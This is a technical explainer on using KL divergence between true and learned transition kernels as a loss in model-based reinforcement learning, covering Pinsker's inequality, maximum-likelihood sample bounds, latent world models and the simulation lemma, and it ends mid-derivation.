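# KL divergence between true and learned transition kernels as a loss in model-based reinforcement learning

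## What is the KL divergence between a true and a learned transition kernel?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program controlling a robot or a game character, receives a numerical reward after each action and learns to increase its total reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent first uses its recorded experience to build a model of its environment, in effect a simulator, and then evaluates or improves its behaviour inside that model, where it can run many trials without doing damage. The results depend heavily on how good the model is, so training needs a number that measures this. The usual choice is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951.

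### The decision problem

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of such an environment. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state-action pair, a transition kernel, and a discount factor g between 0 and 1. The transition kernel gives the probability of each next state s' from the current state s and action a. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the example of an agent on hard ground that tries to move to a patch of sand. It gets there with probability 0.8 and slips and stays put with probability 0.2. These two probabilities form the kernel's row for that state and action.

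P denotes the true kernel and Q the learned one. The reward function could be learned too, but Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that designers often specify it, which leaves the kernel as the main thing to learn.

A policy pi gives the probability of each action in each state. The discounted return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by g^t. J_P(pi) is the expected discounted return when pi acts in an environment with kernel P, and the value function gives this expectation for each starting state. If rewards lie in [0, R], the return is at most R/(1 − g). For example, an agent that collects a reward of 1 at every step with g = 0.9 has a return of 10.

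The occupancy of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends at each state-action pair. If a run stops with probability 1 − g after every step, the occupancy of a pair is the probability that the run stops there. Occupancies sum to one, and J_P(pi) is the average reward under the occupancy, divided by 1 − g. Because occupancy depends on the kernel, the same policy has one occupancy in the real environment and another in the model. Conventions for normalising occupancies differ, which changes the constants in published bounds. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, normalise as above, whereas Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, leave out the factor 1 − g, so their occupancies sum to 1/(1 − g).

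### Measuring one wrong prediction

Fix a state and an action. P and Q now each supply a probability distribution over next states, and the question is how far apart the two are. The most direct answer is the total variation, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions p and q give to any event:

TV(p, q) = ½ · sum over x of |p(x) − q(x)|

Total variation distance runs from 0, when the distributions coincide, to 1, when they have no outcome in common. Many papers drop the factor ½ and use the L1 distance, which is twice as large.

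The KL divergence starts from surprise. If a forecaster gives an outcome the probability q(x), the surprise when it happens is −ln q(x): close to nothing for a near certainty, about 4.6 for a one-in-a-hundred event. The KL divergence is the extra surprise, on average, of a forecaster who believes q while the outcomes really come from p:

KL(p || q) = sum over x of p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) )

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. Terms with p(x) = 0 count as zero. The divergence is never negative, is zero only when p and q are equal, and has no upper limit.

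Santana gives an example in which the true probabilities of sunny, cloudy and rainy weather are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A forecast of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a KL divergence of 0.085 nats from the truth, and a forecast of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 has a KL divergence of 0.184 nats. Their total variation distances are 0.2 and 0.3, so both measures rank the first forecast as closer to the truth.

Pinsker's inequality ties the two together. Total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence:

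TV(p, q) ≤ √( KL(p || q) / 2 )

For the two weather forecasts, the right-hand side is 0.206 and 0.303, only slightly above the true values. The inequality is much less useful when the divergence is large. At 2 nats its right-hand side reaches 1, and total variation can never exceed 1 anyway. For large divergences, *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, which bounds total variation by √(1 − exp(−KL)). This bound stays below 1 for any finite divergence and is the tighter of the two above about 1.6 nats.

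A small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation, but the converse does not hold. *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L1 balls* (2012) recalls that for every total variation above zero, however small, some pair of distributions has exactly that total variation and an infinite KL divergence.

### From one prediction to a loss

A kernel makes a prediction at every state-action pair, so a loss for kernels has to combine many divergences into one number. The KL loss takes their average:

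L_mu(Q) = expectation over (s, a) drawn from mu of KL( P(·|s, a) || Q(·|s, a) )

This formula combines a divergence, which defines what counts as a bad prediction at a given state-action pair, with a distribution mu over those pairs, which sets how much each one matters. People tend to discuss the divergence and forget mu, although mu causes most of the problems later on.

The formula does not specify mu, and authors choose it differently. Luo and colleagues use the distribution of states and actions that the data-collecting policy produces in the real environment. Ross and Bagnell use an "exploration distribution", which is any distribution over state-action pairs from which the experimenter can sample the system. Dann and colleagues would like mu to be the occupancy of a policy of interest, or an average of the occupancies of several. The loss has the same name in all three cases, but its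 value for the same Q can differ greatly.

Because the loss is an average over mu, a loss of zero means that Q matches P wherever mu puts weight, but Q can be anything elsewhere. A small positive loss does not show how the error is distributed across pairs. An average of 0.01 nats could be 0.01 nats at every pair, or 1 nat at one pair in a hundred and zero at the rest. In the second case, Pinsker's inequality allows a total variation distance of up to 0.71 between P and Q at the bad pairs.

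Pinsker's inequality still gives a bound after averaging. Because the square root is concave, the mu-average of the total variation is at most √(L_mu(Q)/2). Ross and Bagnell state the same result as √(2 L_mu(Q)) because they use the full L1 distance.

### A two-state example

A minimal example has two states and no real choice of action. The reward is 1 per step in state A and 0 in state B. Under the true kernel both states are absorbing, so an agent never leaves the state it starts in. The learned kernel is correct for B, but moves the agent from A to B with probability 0.01 at each step. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses this construction to find how much a small error in a kernel can distort a predicted return.

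At A the true distribution over (A, B) is (1, 0) and the model's is (0.99, 0.01). The total variation is 0.01. (Lobel and Parr, working with the full L1 distance, would enter it as 0.02.) The KL divergence has only one term, because B has true probability zero:

KL = 1 · ln(1/0.99) = −ln 0.99 = 0.01005 nats

The two kernels agree at B, so the divergence there is zero, and the KL loss is 0.01005 times the weight that mu gives to A. The loss is 0.01005 if all the data come from A, 0.005 if half do, and zero if none do, even though the model is still wrong at A.

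The example also shows how an occupancy depends on the kernel. If the agent starts in A and g = 0.99, the occupancy of A is 1 in the real environment, since the agent never leaves, but (1 − g)/(1 − 0.99g), or about 0.50, in the model. An error of one per cent per step therefore moves about half of the discounted time to the wrong state.

Pinsker's inequality gives a loose bound here. From a KL divergence of 0.01005 nats, it bounds the total variation by 0.071, about seven times the actual value of 0.01. The inequality has to hold for every pair of distributions, including pairs whose KL divergence is only about twice the square of their total variation, as is nearly true of the weather forecasts. When the distributions differ only because the model gives a small probability to an event whose true probability is zero, the KL divergence is about equal to the total variation, so taking a square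 root makes the bound much too large.

### Why the true kernel comes first

Now suppose the roles are swapped, so the agent actually leaves A with probability 0.01 but the model gives leaving a probability of 0. The total variation is still 0.01 because it is symmetric in the two distributions. The KL divergence is infinite because it now contains the term 0.01 · ln(0.01/0).

This asymmetry is the main thing to understand about the loss. With the true kernel first, the loss averages over transitions that really happen, so it penalizes a model for giving them too little probability. If the model gives zero probability to a possible transition, the loss is infinite, however rare that transition is. Giving probability to transitions that never occur raises the loss only by leaving less probability for the real ones, which added a hundredth of a nat in the original example.

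The divergence becomes infinite only when the model gives leaving a probability of exactly zero, and it grows slowly as that probability shrinks. If the true probability is 0.01 and the model's is one in ten thousand, the divergence is 0.036 nats. At one in a million it is 0.082, and each further factor of ten adds about 0.023. A model can therefore underestimate the probability of a rare event by a factor of ten thousand and still have a loss that looks small.

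With continuous states, the sums become integrals over probability densities, and the same asymmetry means that the divergence penalizes a model more for understating the spread of next states than for overstating it by the same factor. Luo and colleagues note that learned models often output a Gaussian distribution over next states, with a mean and a spread that depend on the state and action. If the true distribution is also Gaussian and the model has the correct mean, the KL divergence is 0.81 nats when the model's standard deviation is half the true one, but only 0.32 nats when it is double.

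*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) assumes that the transition probabilities have a density, so that the KL divergence makes sense on a continuous state space. A deterministic environment violates this assumption because its next state is a single point. A Gaussian model gives any single point probability zero, so the divergence is infinite even if the model's mean is exactly right and its spread is tiny.

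The order of the arguments also determines which model fits best under misspecification, when no model in the class can match the truth. Suppose an object jumps one metre to the left or right with equal probability, plus a little noise, and the model can only output a single Gaussian. Under KL with the truth first, the best fit has its mean in the middle and a standard deviation of about a metre, because it must give reasonable probability to both outcomes. Its most likely prediction is therefore a place where the object never lands. With the model first, the best fit is centred near one of the two sides and ignores the other. Which is the better simulator depends on what the agent wants to do with it, which the divergence does not take into account.

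### Why anyone uses it

KL divergence has a practical advantage over total variation because it can be minimised from samples, although total variation is symmetric, always finite, and more directly useful for bounding a policy's return. An agent that tries action a in state s observes one next state, not the probabilities of all possible next states. For a true kernel P and a learned kernel Q, KL(P‖Q) is the average of ln P(s'|s, a) minus the average of ln Q(s'|s, a), with s' drawn from the real environment in both. The first term does not depend on Q, so training can ignore it, and the second can be estimated from observed transitions and the model's own probabilities. In the reverse divergence, KL(Q‖P), s' is drawn from the model, so the term containing the unknown ln P depends on Q and training cannot ignore it.

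Total variation cannot be split this way, because the unknown P(s'|s, a) sits inside an absolute value together with Q. Ross and Bagnell conclude that the L1 distance can be neither evaluated nor optimised from sampled transitions, which is a little too strong as a general statement. Dann and colleagues rewrite total variation using a critic, a second function with values between −1 and 1 that is trained to distinguish real next states from simulated ones, and they train the model against it. This makes the training problem adversarial, and the guarantee depends on how rich the class of critics is. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, calls total variation "hard to estimate/minimize directly", allows for exceptions of this sort, and describes the usual approach in theoretical work, which is to fit the model by maximum likelihood,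 show that the KL divergence is small, and use Pinsker's inequality to bound total variation.

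## How is the loss minimised from samples, and what does its value show?

The training data are transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state that the environment produced. Maximum likelihood training selects the kernel that makes those next states most probable. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes maximum likelihood followed by planning inside the fitted model as perhaps the simplest and most standard form of model-based reinforcement learning.

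Training programs usually minimise the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln Q(s'|s, a) over the observed transitions. Its link to the KL loss takes one line of algebra. For any single transition,

−ln Q(s'|s, a) = ln( P(s'|s, a) / Q(s'|s, a) ) − ln P(s'|s, a)

Now average both sides over state-action pairs from mu and next states from P. The first term on the right becomes the KL loss. The second becomes the entropy of the true kernel, the average surprise that remains for a forecaster who knows P exactly:

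expected negative log-likelihood = L_mu(Q) + entropy of P, averaged over mu

The entropy depends on the environment and on mu but not on Q, so any kernel that minimises the left-hand side also minimises the KL loss.

### The unknown floor

The expected negative log-likelihood cannot fall below the entropy of the true transition distribution, and that entropy is unknown when only sampled transitions are available. In the earlier example, an agent tries to reach a patch of sand and slips with probability 0.2. A perfect model has an expected negative log-likelihood of 0.500 nats. A model that puts the slip probability at 0.3 has 0.526, so its KL divergence from the truth is 0.026. On firmer ground, where the true slip probability is 0.05, a perfect model has an expected negative log-likelihood of 0.199. A model that puts the slip probability there at 0.4 has 0.531, so its KL divergence is 0.333.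 The training curves of the two imperfect models would level off at almost the same height, although the second model's KL divergence is thirteen times the first's.

The difference between two models' negative log-likelihoods equals the difference between their KL losses, because the entropy floor is the same for both and cancels. On the slippery ground, a model that gives slipping a probability of 0.5 has a negative log-likelihood of 0.693. This is 0.167 higher than that of the model that gives it 0.3, so its KL loss is also 0.167 higher. The comparison holds only if both models are evaluated on the same data, and it is safest on transitions that neither trained on, since a model fits its own training transitions better than new ones.

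Negative log-likelihoods are also comparable between models only if the models have densities with respect to a common reference measure, such as length or volume in a continuous state space. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets up maximum likelihood for models of this kind. Converting positions from metres to centimetres, for example, raises the negative log-likelihood by ln 100, about 4.6 nats, for every coordinate, while the KL loss stays the same.

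The entropy of the true transition kernel, which is the lowest expected negative log-likelihood a model can reach, can sometimes be known or estimated. In a deterministic environment with discrete states the entropy is zero, so the negative log-likelihood equals the KL loss. With a simulator that can return to the same state many times, an experimenter can estimate the entropy from repeated draws. This isn't possible for a robot that visits each continuous state only once.

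### Gaussian models and nearly deterministic systems

Suppose the next state is a single number, and the true kernel gives it a Gaussian distribution with variance v. The model has the right variance, but its mean is off by an amount b. Then

KL(P || Q) = b² / (2v)

With several coordinates of equal variance, b² becomes the squared distance between the two means. An error of 0.1 in the mean adds 0.5 nats to the loss if the standard deviation is 0.1, and 50 nats if it is 0.01. If the units are metres, the model misplaces the robot by ten centimetres in both cases, which matters little if the robot only has to stay a metre from a wall. The KL divergence measures the error relative to the noise, which may be unrelated to the task.

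With a fixed variance v, the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian model is the squared prediction error divided by 2v, plus a constant. Maximum likelihood is then least squares, and Ross and Bagnell note that for linear models it amounts to linear regression. According to Jiang, most work in deep reinforcement learning trains a deterministic predictor on a distance between predicted and observed next states, and very little trains a stochastic model by maximum likelihood. That is a little too strong, since a well-established line of work uses Gaussian models. For example, *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning* (Fröhlich, Zeilinger and colleagues, 2021) uses an ensemble of neural networks that each output a Gaussian over the next state and reward, a design taken from earlier work.

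Mean squared error also has a floor, which is the variance of the noise. A model that misses the mean by 0.01 everywhere in a noisy system with standard deviation 0.1 has a mean squared error of 0.0101, and so does a model that misses it by 0.1 everywhere in a quiet system with standard deviation 0.01. If each model has the correct variance, the KL divergence is 0.005 nats in the noisy system and 50 nats in the quiet one.

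A model that learns its own variance pays much less for the same error. The best variance it can output is v + b², which treats the error as extra noise, and the divergence becomes

½ · ln(1 + b²/v)

For the quiet system this gives 2.3 nats instead of 50. The divergence now grows only logarithmically as v shrinks, but it still has no limit. At 2.3 nats, Pinsker's inequality already gives a bound above 1 on the total variation, which can't exceed 1 anyway. The divergence can't be read from the training curve, because both models converge to a variance of 0.0101 and a negative log-likelihood of −0.88. (Densities can exceed 1, so negative values are normal.) The floor is also −0.88 in the noisy system, but −3.19 in the quiet one.

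At v = 0 the environment is deterministic and the identity does not hold, because the KL divergence is infinite and the entropy is minus infinity. The negative log-likelihood is still finite, and equals 1.42 + ln b if the model's standard deviation matches its error b. It falls by 2.3 nats each time the error shrinks by a factor of ten, and can keep falling for as long as training continues, while the KL divergence stays infinite.

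If the transition kernels are deterministic, even a small prediction error makes the KL divergence between them infinite, so a bound on return that contains the KL loss becomes vacuous. Fröhlich and colleagues find the same problem in an earlier bound on the difference in return between two environments. The divergence in that bound covers actions as well as next states, and they call the bound vacuous for deterministic policies because the KL divergence between distributions that do not overlap is infinite. They use the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other and so stays small when two points are close. Total variation would not have helped, since it is 1 between point masses at any two distinct points. The problem also arises outside model learning. *Well-Posed KL-Regularized Control via Wasserstein and Kalman-Wasserstein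 KL Divergences* (2026), which deals with KL as a penalty in control problems, calls it the "low-noise degeneracy" of KL and proposes divergences that avoid it.

### How close maximum likelihood gets with n samples

So far the loss has been an expectation. With a finite sample, the question is how far the fitted kernel can be from the truth. The standard answer is in terms of the squared Hellinger distance:

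H²(p, q) = ½ · sum over x of ( √p(x) − √q(x) )² = 1 − sum over x of √( p(x) · q(x) )

The squared Hellinger distance H² runs from 0 for equal distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common, and total variation is at most √(2H²). Some definitions of H² leave out the factor ½, which doubles its value.

Suppose that the true kernel is one of N candidates, so the class is realisable, and that the n transitions are independent draws with state-action pairs from mu. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood kernel satisfies

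average over mu of H²( P(·|s, a), Q(·|s, a) ) ≤ ln(N/δ) / n

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), a paper about imitating an expert's actions, gives a guarantee of this kind for estimating any distribution. The guarantee also applies to transition kernels, because the whole triple (s, a, s') can be treated as the outcome. The probability that each candidate assigns to a triple then includes the same unknown factor mu, so mu doesn't affect which candidate is chosen.

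The proof considers a wrong kernel Q whose average squared Hellinger distance from P is h. Maximum likelihood can select Q only if Q makes the data at least as probable as P does. In that case, the product of √(Q/P), evaluated at the observed next state of each of the n transitions, is at least 1. The expected value of each factor is the average of the sum of √(PQ) over next states, which is 1 − h, so the expected product is (1 − h)^n, which is at most exp(−nh). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches 1 with probability no greater than its expectation, so maximum likelihood selects Q with probability at most exp(−nh). If h exceeds ln(N/δ)/n, this probability is less than δ/N. There are at most N such kernels, so the probability of selecting any of them is less than δ.

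With a million candidates, 10,000 transitions and δ = 0.05, the bound on the average squared Hellinger distance is 0.0017, which limits the average total variation to 0.058. With a trillion candidates, the limit on total variation rises only to 0.078. Real model classes are infinite, so the theorems replace the number of candidates, N, with the number of kernels needed to approximate every member of the class closely. For a table with S states and A actions, Wang and colleagues use a count whose logarithm grows as S²A. With 100 states and 4 actions, S²A is 40,000, so the guarantee means little until there are well over 40,000 transitions.

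An agent's transitions are not independent, since each state depends on the ones before. Wang and colleagues cite a version of the bound that lets the state-action pairs depend on the whole history in any way, provided that each next state comes from the true kernel. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true kernel's total log-likelihood is within 4 · ln(N/δ) of the best, and every kernel within that margin has squared Hellinger distances from the true kernel that sum to at most 22 · ln(N/δ) over all the transitions. Differences in likelihood can therefore be used as a test, because a candidate that trails the best by more than the margin is very unlikely to be the true kernel. In the example with a million candidates, the margin is about 67 nats for the whole data set, or 0.0067 nats per transition if there are 10,000 transitions.

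The guarantee uses the Hellinger distance because the log-ratio ln(P/Q) has no upper limit. The KL divergence is the average of that log-ratio, and a huge value on an outcome too rare to appear in the sample can dominate the average. The proof above uses the square root of the inverse ratio, whose average is never above 1. Foster and colleagues point out that this makes the guarantee hold at any scale of the log-loss. They add that comparable results stated in KL need a lower limit on the probabilities the models assign, and they expect that requirement to be inherent to KL.

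The usual theoretical route, which Jiang describes, goes from maximum likelihood to a small KL divergence and then through Pinsker's inequality to total variation, but its first step needs an extra condition. Going through the Hellinger distance instead avoids both that condition and Pinsker's inequality. It also removes the penalty on deterministic systems, which make the KL divergence blow up. Wang and colleagues show that the gap between the learned policy and a comparison policy that the data cover well generally shrinks like 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded trajectories, and faster, like 1/K, when the true kernel is deterministic and belongs to the model class.

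### Transitions that never appeared in the data

The simplest model of a discrete environment is a table of observed frequencies, which is also the maximum-likelihood estimate when the model class contains every possible table. Suppose that from some state-action pair the environment moves to X with probability 0.99 and to Y with probability 0.01, and the data contain 100 transitions from this pair. The chance that Y never occurs is 0.99^100, about 37 per cent. If so, the table gives Y probability zero and the KL divergence is infinite, although the total variation is only 0.01 and the squared Hellinger distance is 0.005.

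With 1,000 transitions, the chance of missing Y falls to about 4 in 100,000. But if an environment has 10,000 such pairs, each with 1,000 transitions, there is still a 35 per cent chance that the data for at least one pair lack its rare outcome, and one infinite term makes the whole KL loss infinite. Since the chance of missing an outcome is never zero, the expected KL loss of the frequency table is infinite for every sample size.

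None of this is visible on the training data. If all 100 transitions went to X, the table predicts them all with certainty and its training loss is 0, below the true minimum expected loss of 0.056 nats. On held-out data, the loss stays at 0 until the first transition to Y, when it becomes infinite.

The usual fix for zero counts is smoothing, which adds a small constant to every count before computing the frequencies. The size of the constant matters. Suppose an environment has 1,000 states, the true next-state probabilities are 0.99 for X and 0.01 for Y, and all 100 sampled transitions went to X. Adding 1 to every count gives most of the probability to the unvisited states and leaves X with 0.09. The KL divergence is then 2.4 nats, which is finite but still very high. Adding 1/1,000 to every count instead leaves X with 0.990 and gives Y about one in 100,000, for a divergence of 0.069 nats.

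Smoothing works because it limits the density ratio P/Q. If P is nowhere more than B times Q, a standard inequality converts one distance into the other:

KL(P || Q) ≤ (4 + 2 ln B) · H²(P, Q)

In the smoothed example, B is about 1,000 and the squared Hellinger distance is 0.0096, so the inequality bounds the KL divergence at 0.17, about two and a half times its actual value of 0.069. Because B enters only through its logarithm, even a crude lower limit on the model's probabilities is enough to turn a Hellinger guarantee into a KL guarantee. Gaussian models never give a next state zero density, but their tails fall off so fast that the ratio of true to model density can still be enormous. To get the same guarantee, they need a lower limit on the variance or a restricted range of states.

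### When no model in the class is right

If the model class does not contain the true kernel, maximum likelihood with unlimited data converges on the member with the smallest KL loss. Suppose the agent slips with probability 0.1 on half of the state-action pairs in the data and 0.3 on the other half, but the model has only one slip probability for all of them. The best value is the average, 0.2, which leaves a KL loss of 0.032 nats. The training curve then levels off at the entropy of the true transitions plus 0.032. A researcher who sees only this total cannot tell whether a richer model would help or whether the environment is just noisy, and would have to train the richer model to find out.

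The best single slip probability also depends on mu. If 90 per cent of the data came from the firmer ground, it would be 0.12. In the realisable case the true kernel is a minimiser whatever mu is, but under misspecification the best compromise depends on mu, which matters for a policy that often visits states that are rare in the data.

Ross and Bagnell split the fitted model's KL loss into the smallest loss any model in the class can achieve and a generalisation error, which typically falls as 1/√m for m transitions, or roughly as 1/m in ideal conditions. With enough data, the model class limits performance.

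Foster and colleagues extend the Hellinger guarantee to this case by adding the term ln(1 + χ²) to the bound. Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of P/Q under the true distribution minus 1, taken for the best member of the class. The added term is never smaller than the KL divergence. In the slip example it is about 0.06, nearly twice the remaining KL loss, and it is infinite if every member of the class gives zero probability to something that really happens. They also show that if the optimiser stops short of the highest average log-likelihood by some number of nats, the bound on the squared Hellinger distance (defined with the factor ½) grows by the same number.

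### Learned latent states

When observations are images, predicting every pixel of the next one is hard and mostly pointless. Many systems therefore learn an encoder, which compresses each observation into a smaller latent state, and a kernel that predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. The obvious loss is the negative log-likelihood of the next latent state. Jiang shows that if the encoder and the kernel train together, training can lower this loss by making the target easier to predict. This is possible because the encoder determines the target as well as the input, so the entropy floor is no longer constant.

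The extreme case is an encoder that maps every observation to the same latent state, which makes prediction perfect and the loss zero. Jiang rules this out by considering only encoders that keep enough information to predict rewards, but the problem remains, as in this example. An agent starts in a hall and moves to room A or room B with equal probability, whatever it does. It then picks one of three actions. "Left" leads to the goal from A, "right" leads to the goal from B, and every other choice ends the episode. The reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The data come from an agent that picks its actions at random.

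An encoder can represent rooms A and B separately or merge them. Either kind predicts rewards perfectly, because neither room has a reward of its own. The table gives the totals for one episode, in nats.

| Encoder | Entropy floor | KL loss | Negative log-likelihood | Chance of reaching the goal with the best policy in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps A and B apart | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 1 |
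| Merges A and B | 0 | 0.462 | 0.462 | ½ |

If the encoder keeps the rooms apart, the model cannot predict the coin flip in the hall but predicts everything after it correctly. Merging the rooms removes the flip from the latent state. The loss then comes only from later steps where the agent goes left or right, because the model cannot predict whether that leads to the goal, and random data contain such an action only two times in three. The worse encoder therefore has the lower loss, even with unlimited data, and more useless actions would widen the gap.

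Training should minimise the excess over the floor, which is zero for the good encoder. Estimating this excess requires the entropy of the next latent state given the full current observation, which cannot be estimated from one recorded next state per observation. Jiang compares this to the double-sampling problem in value-based reinforcement learning, where an unbiased estimate of the error needs two independent next states from the same starting point. The loss probably works when the true latent dynamics are deterministic, since a good encoder's floor is then zero too. Adding a decoder that turns latent states back into observations also makes the floor the same for all models again, because they all predict the same thing. But the encoder, latent kernel and decoder together then form an ordinary model of observations, which brings back the difficulty of predicting images.

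### The KL term in world models

Some agents train with a KL loss that differs from L_mu(Q). The best-known are the Dreamer agents of Danijar Hafner and colleagues, which learn a latent model of their environment and train a policy inside it. At each step the model produces a prior distribution over the current latent state from the past alone, and a posterior that also uses the new observation. The training loss is the sum of the KL divergence from posterior to prior and a term for reconstructing the observation and the reward.

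The model produces both distributions in this divergence, and neither is the true kernel. The divergence measures how much information the new observation adds to the prediction. In the two-room example, a perfect model that distinguishes A from B gives each a prior probability of one half on leaving the hall. Its posterior is certain, so its KL term there is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. A model whose latent state does not depend on the observation has a KL term of zero. A low value can therefore mean either that the environment is predictable or that the latent state does not depend on the observation.

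If the posterior always puts all its weight on a single discrete latent state, the KL term is exactly the latent negative log-likelihood that Jiang criticises, and it favours merging the rooms for the same reason. The reconstruction term discourages merging, because a decoder cannot reconstruct the right room from a latent state that does not distinguish them. But merging increases the reconstruction loss only slightly if the rooms look alike, for example if they differ only by a small sign on the wall.

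The sum of the two terms connects to the KL loss. With both at full weight, the sum is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the observations and rewards, whose expected value is the KL divergence between the true and modelled sequences plus the entropy of the true sequences, which training cannot reduce. Practical versions weaken this connection. DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, stops penalising the KL term once it falls below 1 nat, and it trains the prior towards the posterior more strongly than the posterior towards the prior. These changes help to keep the latent state informative, but they also mean that the training loss is no longer a bound on the negative log-likelihood.

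## How does the loss bound the error in a policy's predicted return?

An agent that evaluates a policy pi inside its model computes J_Q(pi), the return under the learned kernel. When it follows that policy in the real environment, its return is J_P(pi). The KL loss is a useful guide only if a small loss keeps the two returns close. The bound that guarantees this comes from an identity that can also be used to compare two policies in the same environment.

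### An identity for the return

Let f be any bounded function of the state. Pf(s, a) denotes the average of f(s') over next states s' drawn from P(·|s, a), d_P^pi denotes the occupancy of pi under the kernel P, and s0 is the starting state. Then

J_P(pi) = E f(s0) + 1/(1 − g) · average over d_P^pi of ( r(s, a) + g · Pf(s, a) − f(s) )

The proof sums g^t · ( g · f(s_{t+1}) − f(s_t) ) over all steps t of a single run. The positive part of each term cancels the negative part of the next, so the sum equals −f(s0). The discounted sum of rewards therefore equals f(s0) plus the discounted sum of r + g · f(s') − f(s). Taking expectations gives the identity, because an expected discounted sum over steps is 1/(1 − g) times an average over the occupancy.

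The identity holds even if f describes the environment very badly. In the two-state environment from earlier, an agent that starts in A earns 1 at every step forever, so with g = 0.99 its return is 100. Suppose f assigns 60 to A and 0 to B. At A, the term in the average is 1 + 59.4 − 60 = 0.4, so the identity gives 60 + 100 · 0.4 = 100, which is the correct return.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017) derives the identity in order to improve a policy while keeping a separate cost under a limit. It treats f as an estimate of the value function, as in the example, so E f(s0) is the estimated return and the other term corrects it by the average one-step inconsistency of the estimate. The paper also points out that reward shaping, which adds g · f(s') − f(s) to every reward to guide learning, shifts the return of every policy by the same constant, so it does not change which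 policy is best.

### Two policies in one environment

Let pi' be a second policy, and let f be its value function in the real environment. Then r + g · Pf is the expected return from taking action a once and following pi' afterwards. Subtracting f(s) leaves the advantage A'(s, a), the amount by which action a beats the usual behaviour of pi' in that state. Since E f(s0) is now J_P(pi'), the identity becomes

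J_P(pi) − J_P(pi') = 1/(1 − g) · average over d_P^pi of A'(s, a)

This is the performance-difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002) proved by the same cancellation in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. They multiply all values by 1 − g to keep them between 0 and R, which leaves the formula unchanged because both sides shrink by the same factor.

For example, suppose the agent in state A can either stay or leave for B. The policy pi' always stays and has a return of 100. The policy pi leaves with probability 0.01 at each step. Leaving earns 1 now and nothing afterwards, so its advantage relative to pi' is 1 − 100 = −99, and the average advantage of pi in A is −0.99. Because pi spends 50.25 per cent of its discounted time in A, the difference in return is 100 · 0.5025 · (−0.99) = −49.75, which gives pi a return of 50.25.

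The lemma averages the advantages of pi' over the states that pi visits. If an agent changes its policy slightly, its return changes in proportion to the advantages at the states it already visits. But its distance from the best policy depends on the advantages at the states the best policy visits, which may be quite different. Kakade and Langford call this a "measure mismatch" and address it by improving the policy over a more uniform distribution of states. Model learning has a similar mismatch when the training data and the policy cover different states.

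### One policy in two environments

Now keep the policy fixed and change the kernel. Let V_Q be the value function of pi in the model, and use it as f. By definition, the value of a state in the model equals the expected reward there plus g times the expected value of the next state under Q. So if Q replaced P in the identity, the term in the average would be zero at every state, once averaged over the actions of pi. With P in place, only the difference between the kernels survives:

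J_P(pi) − J_Q(pi) = g/(1 − g) · average over d_P^pi of (P − Q)V_Q(s, a)

Here (P − Q)V_Q is the expected value of the next state under the true kernel minus its expected value under the learned one, using the model's value function for both. Jiang also gives this equality, which is the modern form of the simulation lemma. It assumes that the agent knows the reward function. If the model's rewards are also wrong, the right-hand side has an additional term, the average reward error under the same occupancy divided by 1 − g.

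In the two-state example, the learned kernel moves the agent from A to B with probability 0.01, and the true kernel never does. The model's return is therefore 1/(1 − 0.99 · 0.99) = 50.25, the same as the careless policy's, and the gap from the true return is 49.75. The equality gives the same gap. The real agent spends all its time in A, where the true next state has a model value of 50.25 and the predicted next state has an average model value of 0.99 · 50.25. The difference is 0.5025, and 99 · 0.5025 = 49.75.

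The name "simulation lemma" comes from Kearns and Singh (2002), *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, where the lemma has a different form. They wanted an algorithm that learns to act well in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem. Such an algorithm has to know when it has visited a state often enough to trust its estimates there, so they asked how accurate a model must be for its returns to be within a tolerance e of the true ones. Each transition probability and each expected reward may be off by order (e/(N·T·G))², where N is the number of states, T is a horizon of about 1/(1 − g) steps times a logarithm, and G is the largest possible return over T steps. Every policy's return in the model is then within e of its true return.

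Their proof considers paths of T steps. It first sets aside paths that include a very improbable transition, since the total probability of these paths is small. On the remaining paths, a small absolute error in each transition probability is also a small relative error, so the probability of the whole path is nearly right. The bound depends on the number of states, N, because small errors in single entries can add up over N possible next states. The modern equality doesn't depend on N explicitly because it uses the whole difference between the two kernels instead of bounding each entry separately. Luo and colleagues credit Kearns and Singh with a later version, which assumes a limit on the L1 distance between the two kernels at every state-action pair.

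### From the equality to the KL loss

Computing the right-hand side of the simulation lemma during training requires knowing P. Bounding it by the KL loss takes five steps, each of which discards some information.

The first step is to take absolute values inside the average, so that errors can no longer cancel. If the model is too optimistic in one room and equally pessimistic in another that the policy visits just as often, the true gap can be zero, but the bound adds the two errors.

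Next, replace the error in expected value by a total variation. To turn the distribution Q(·|s, a) into P(·|s, a), one has to move an amount TV(P, Q) of probability from some next states to others, and each unit moved changes the expected value by at most the range of V_Q, its largest value minus its smallest. So

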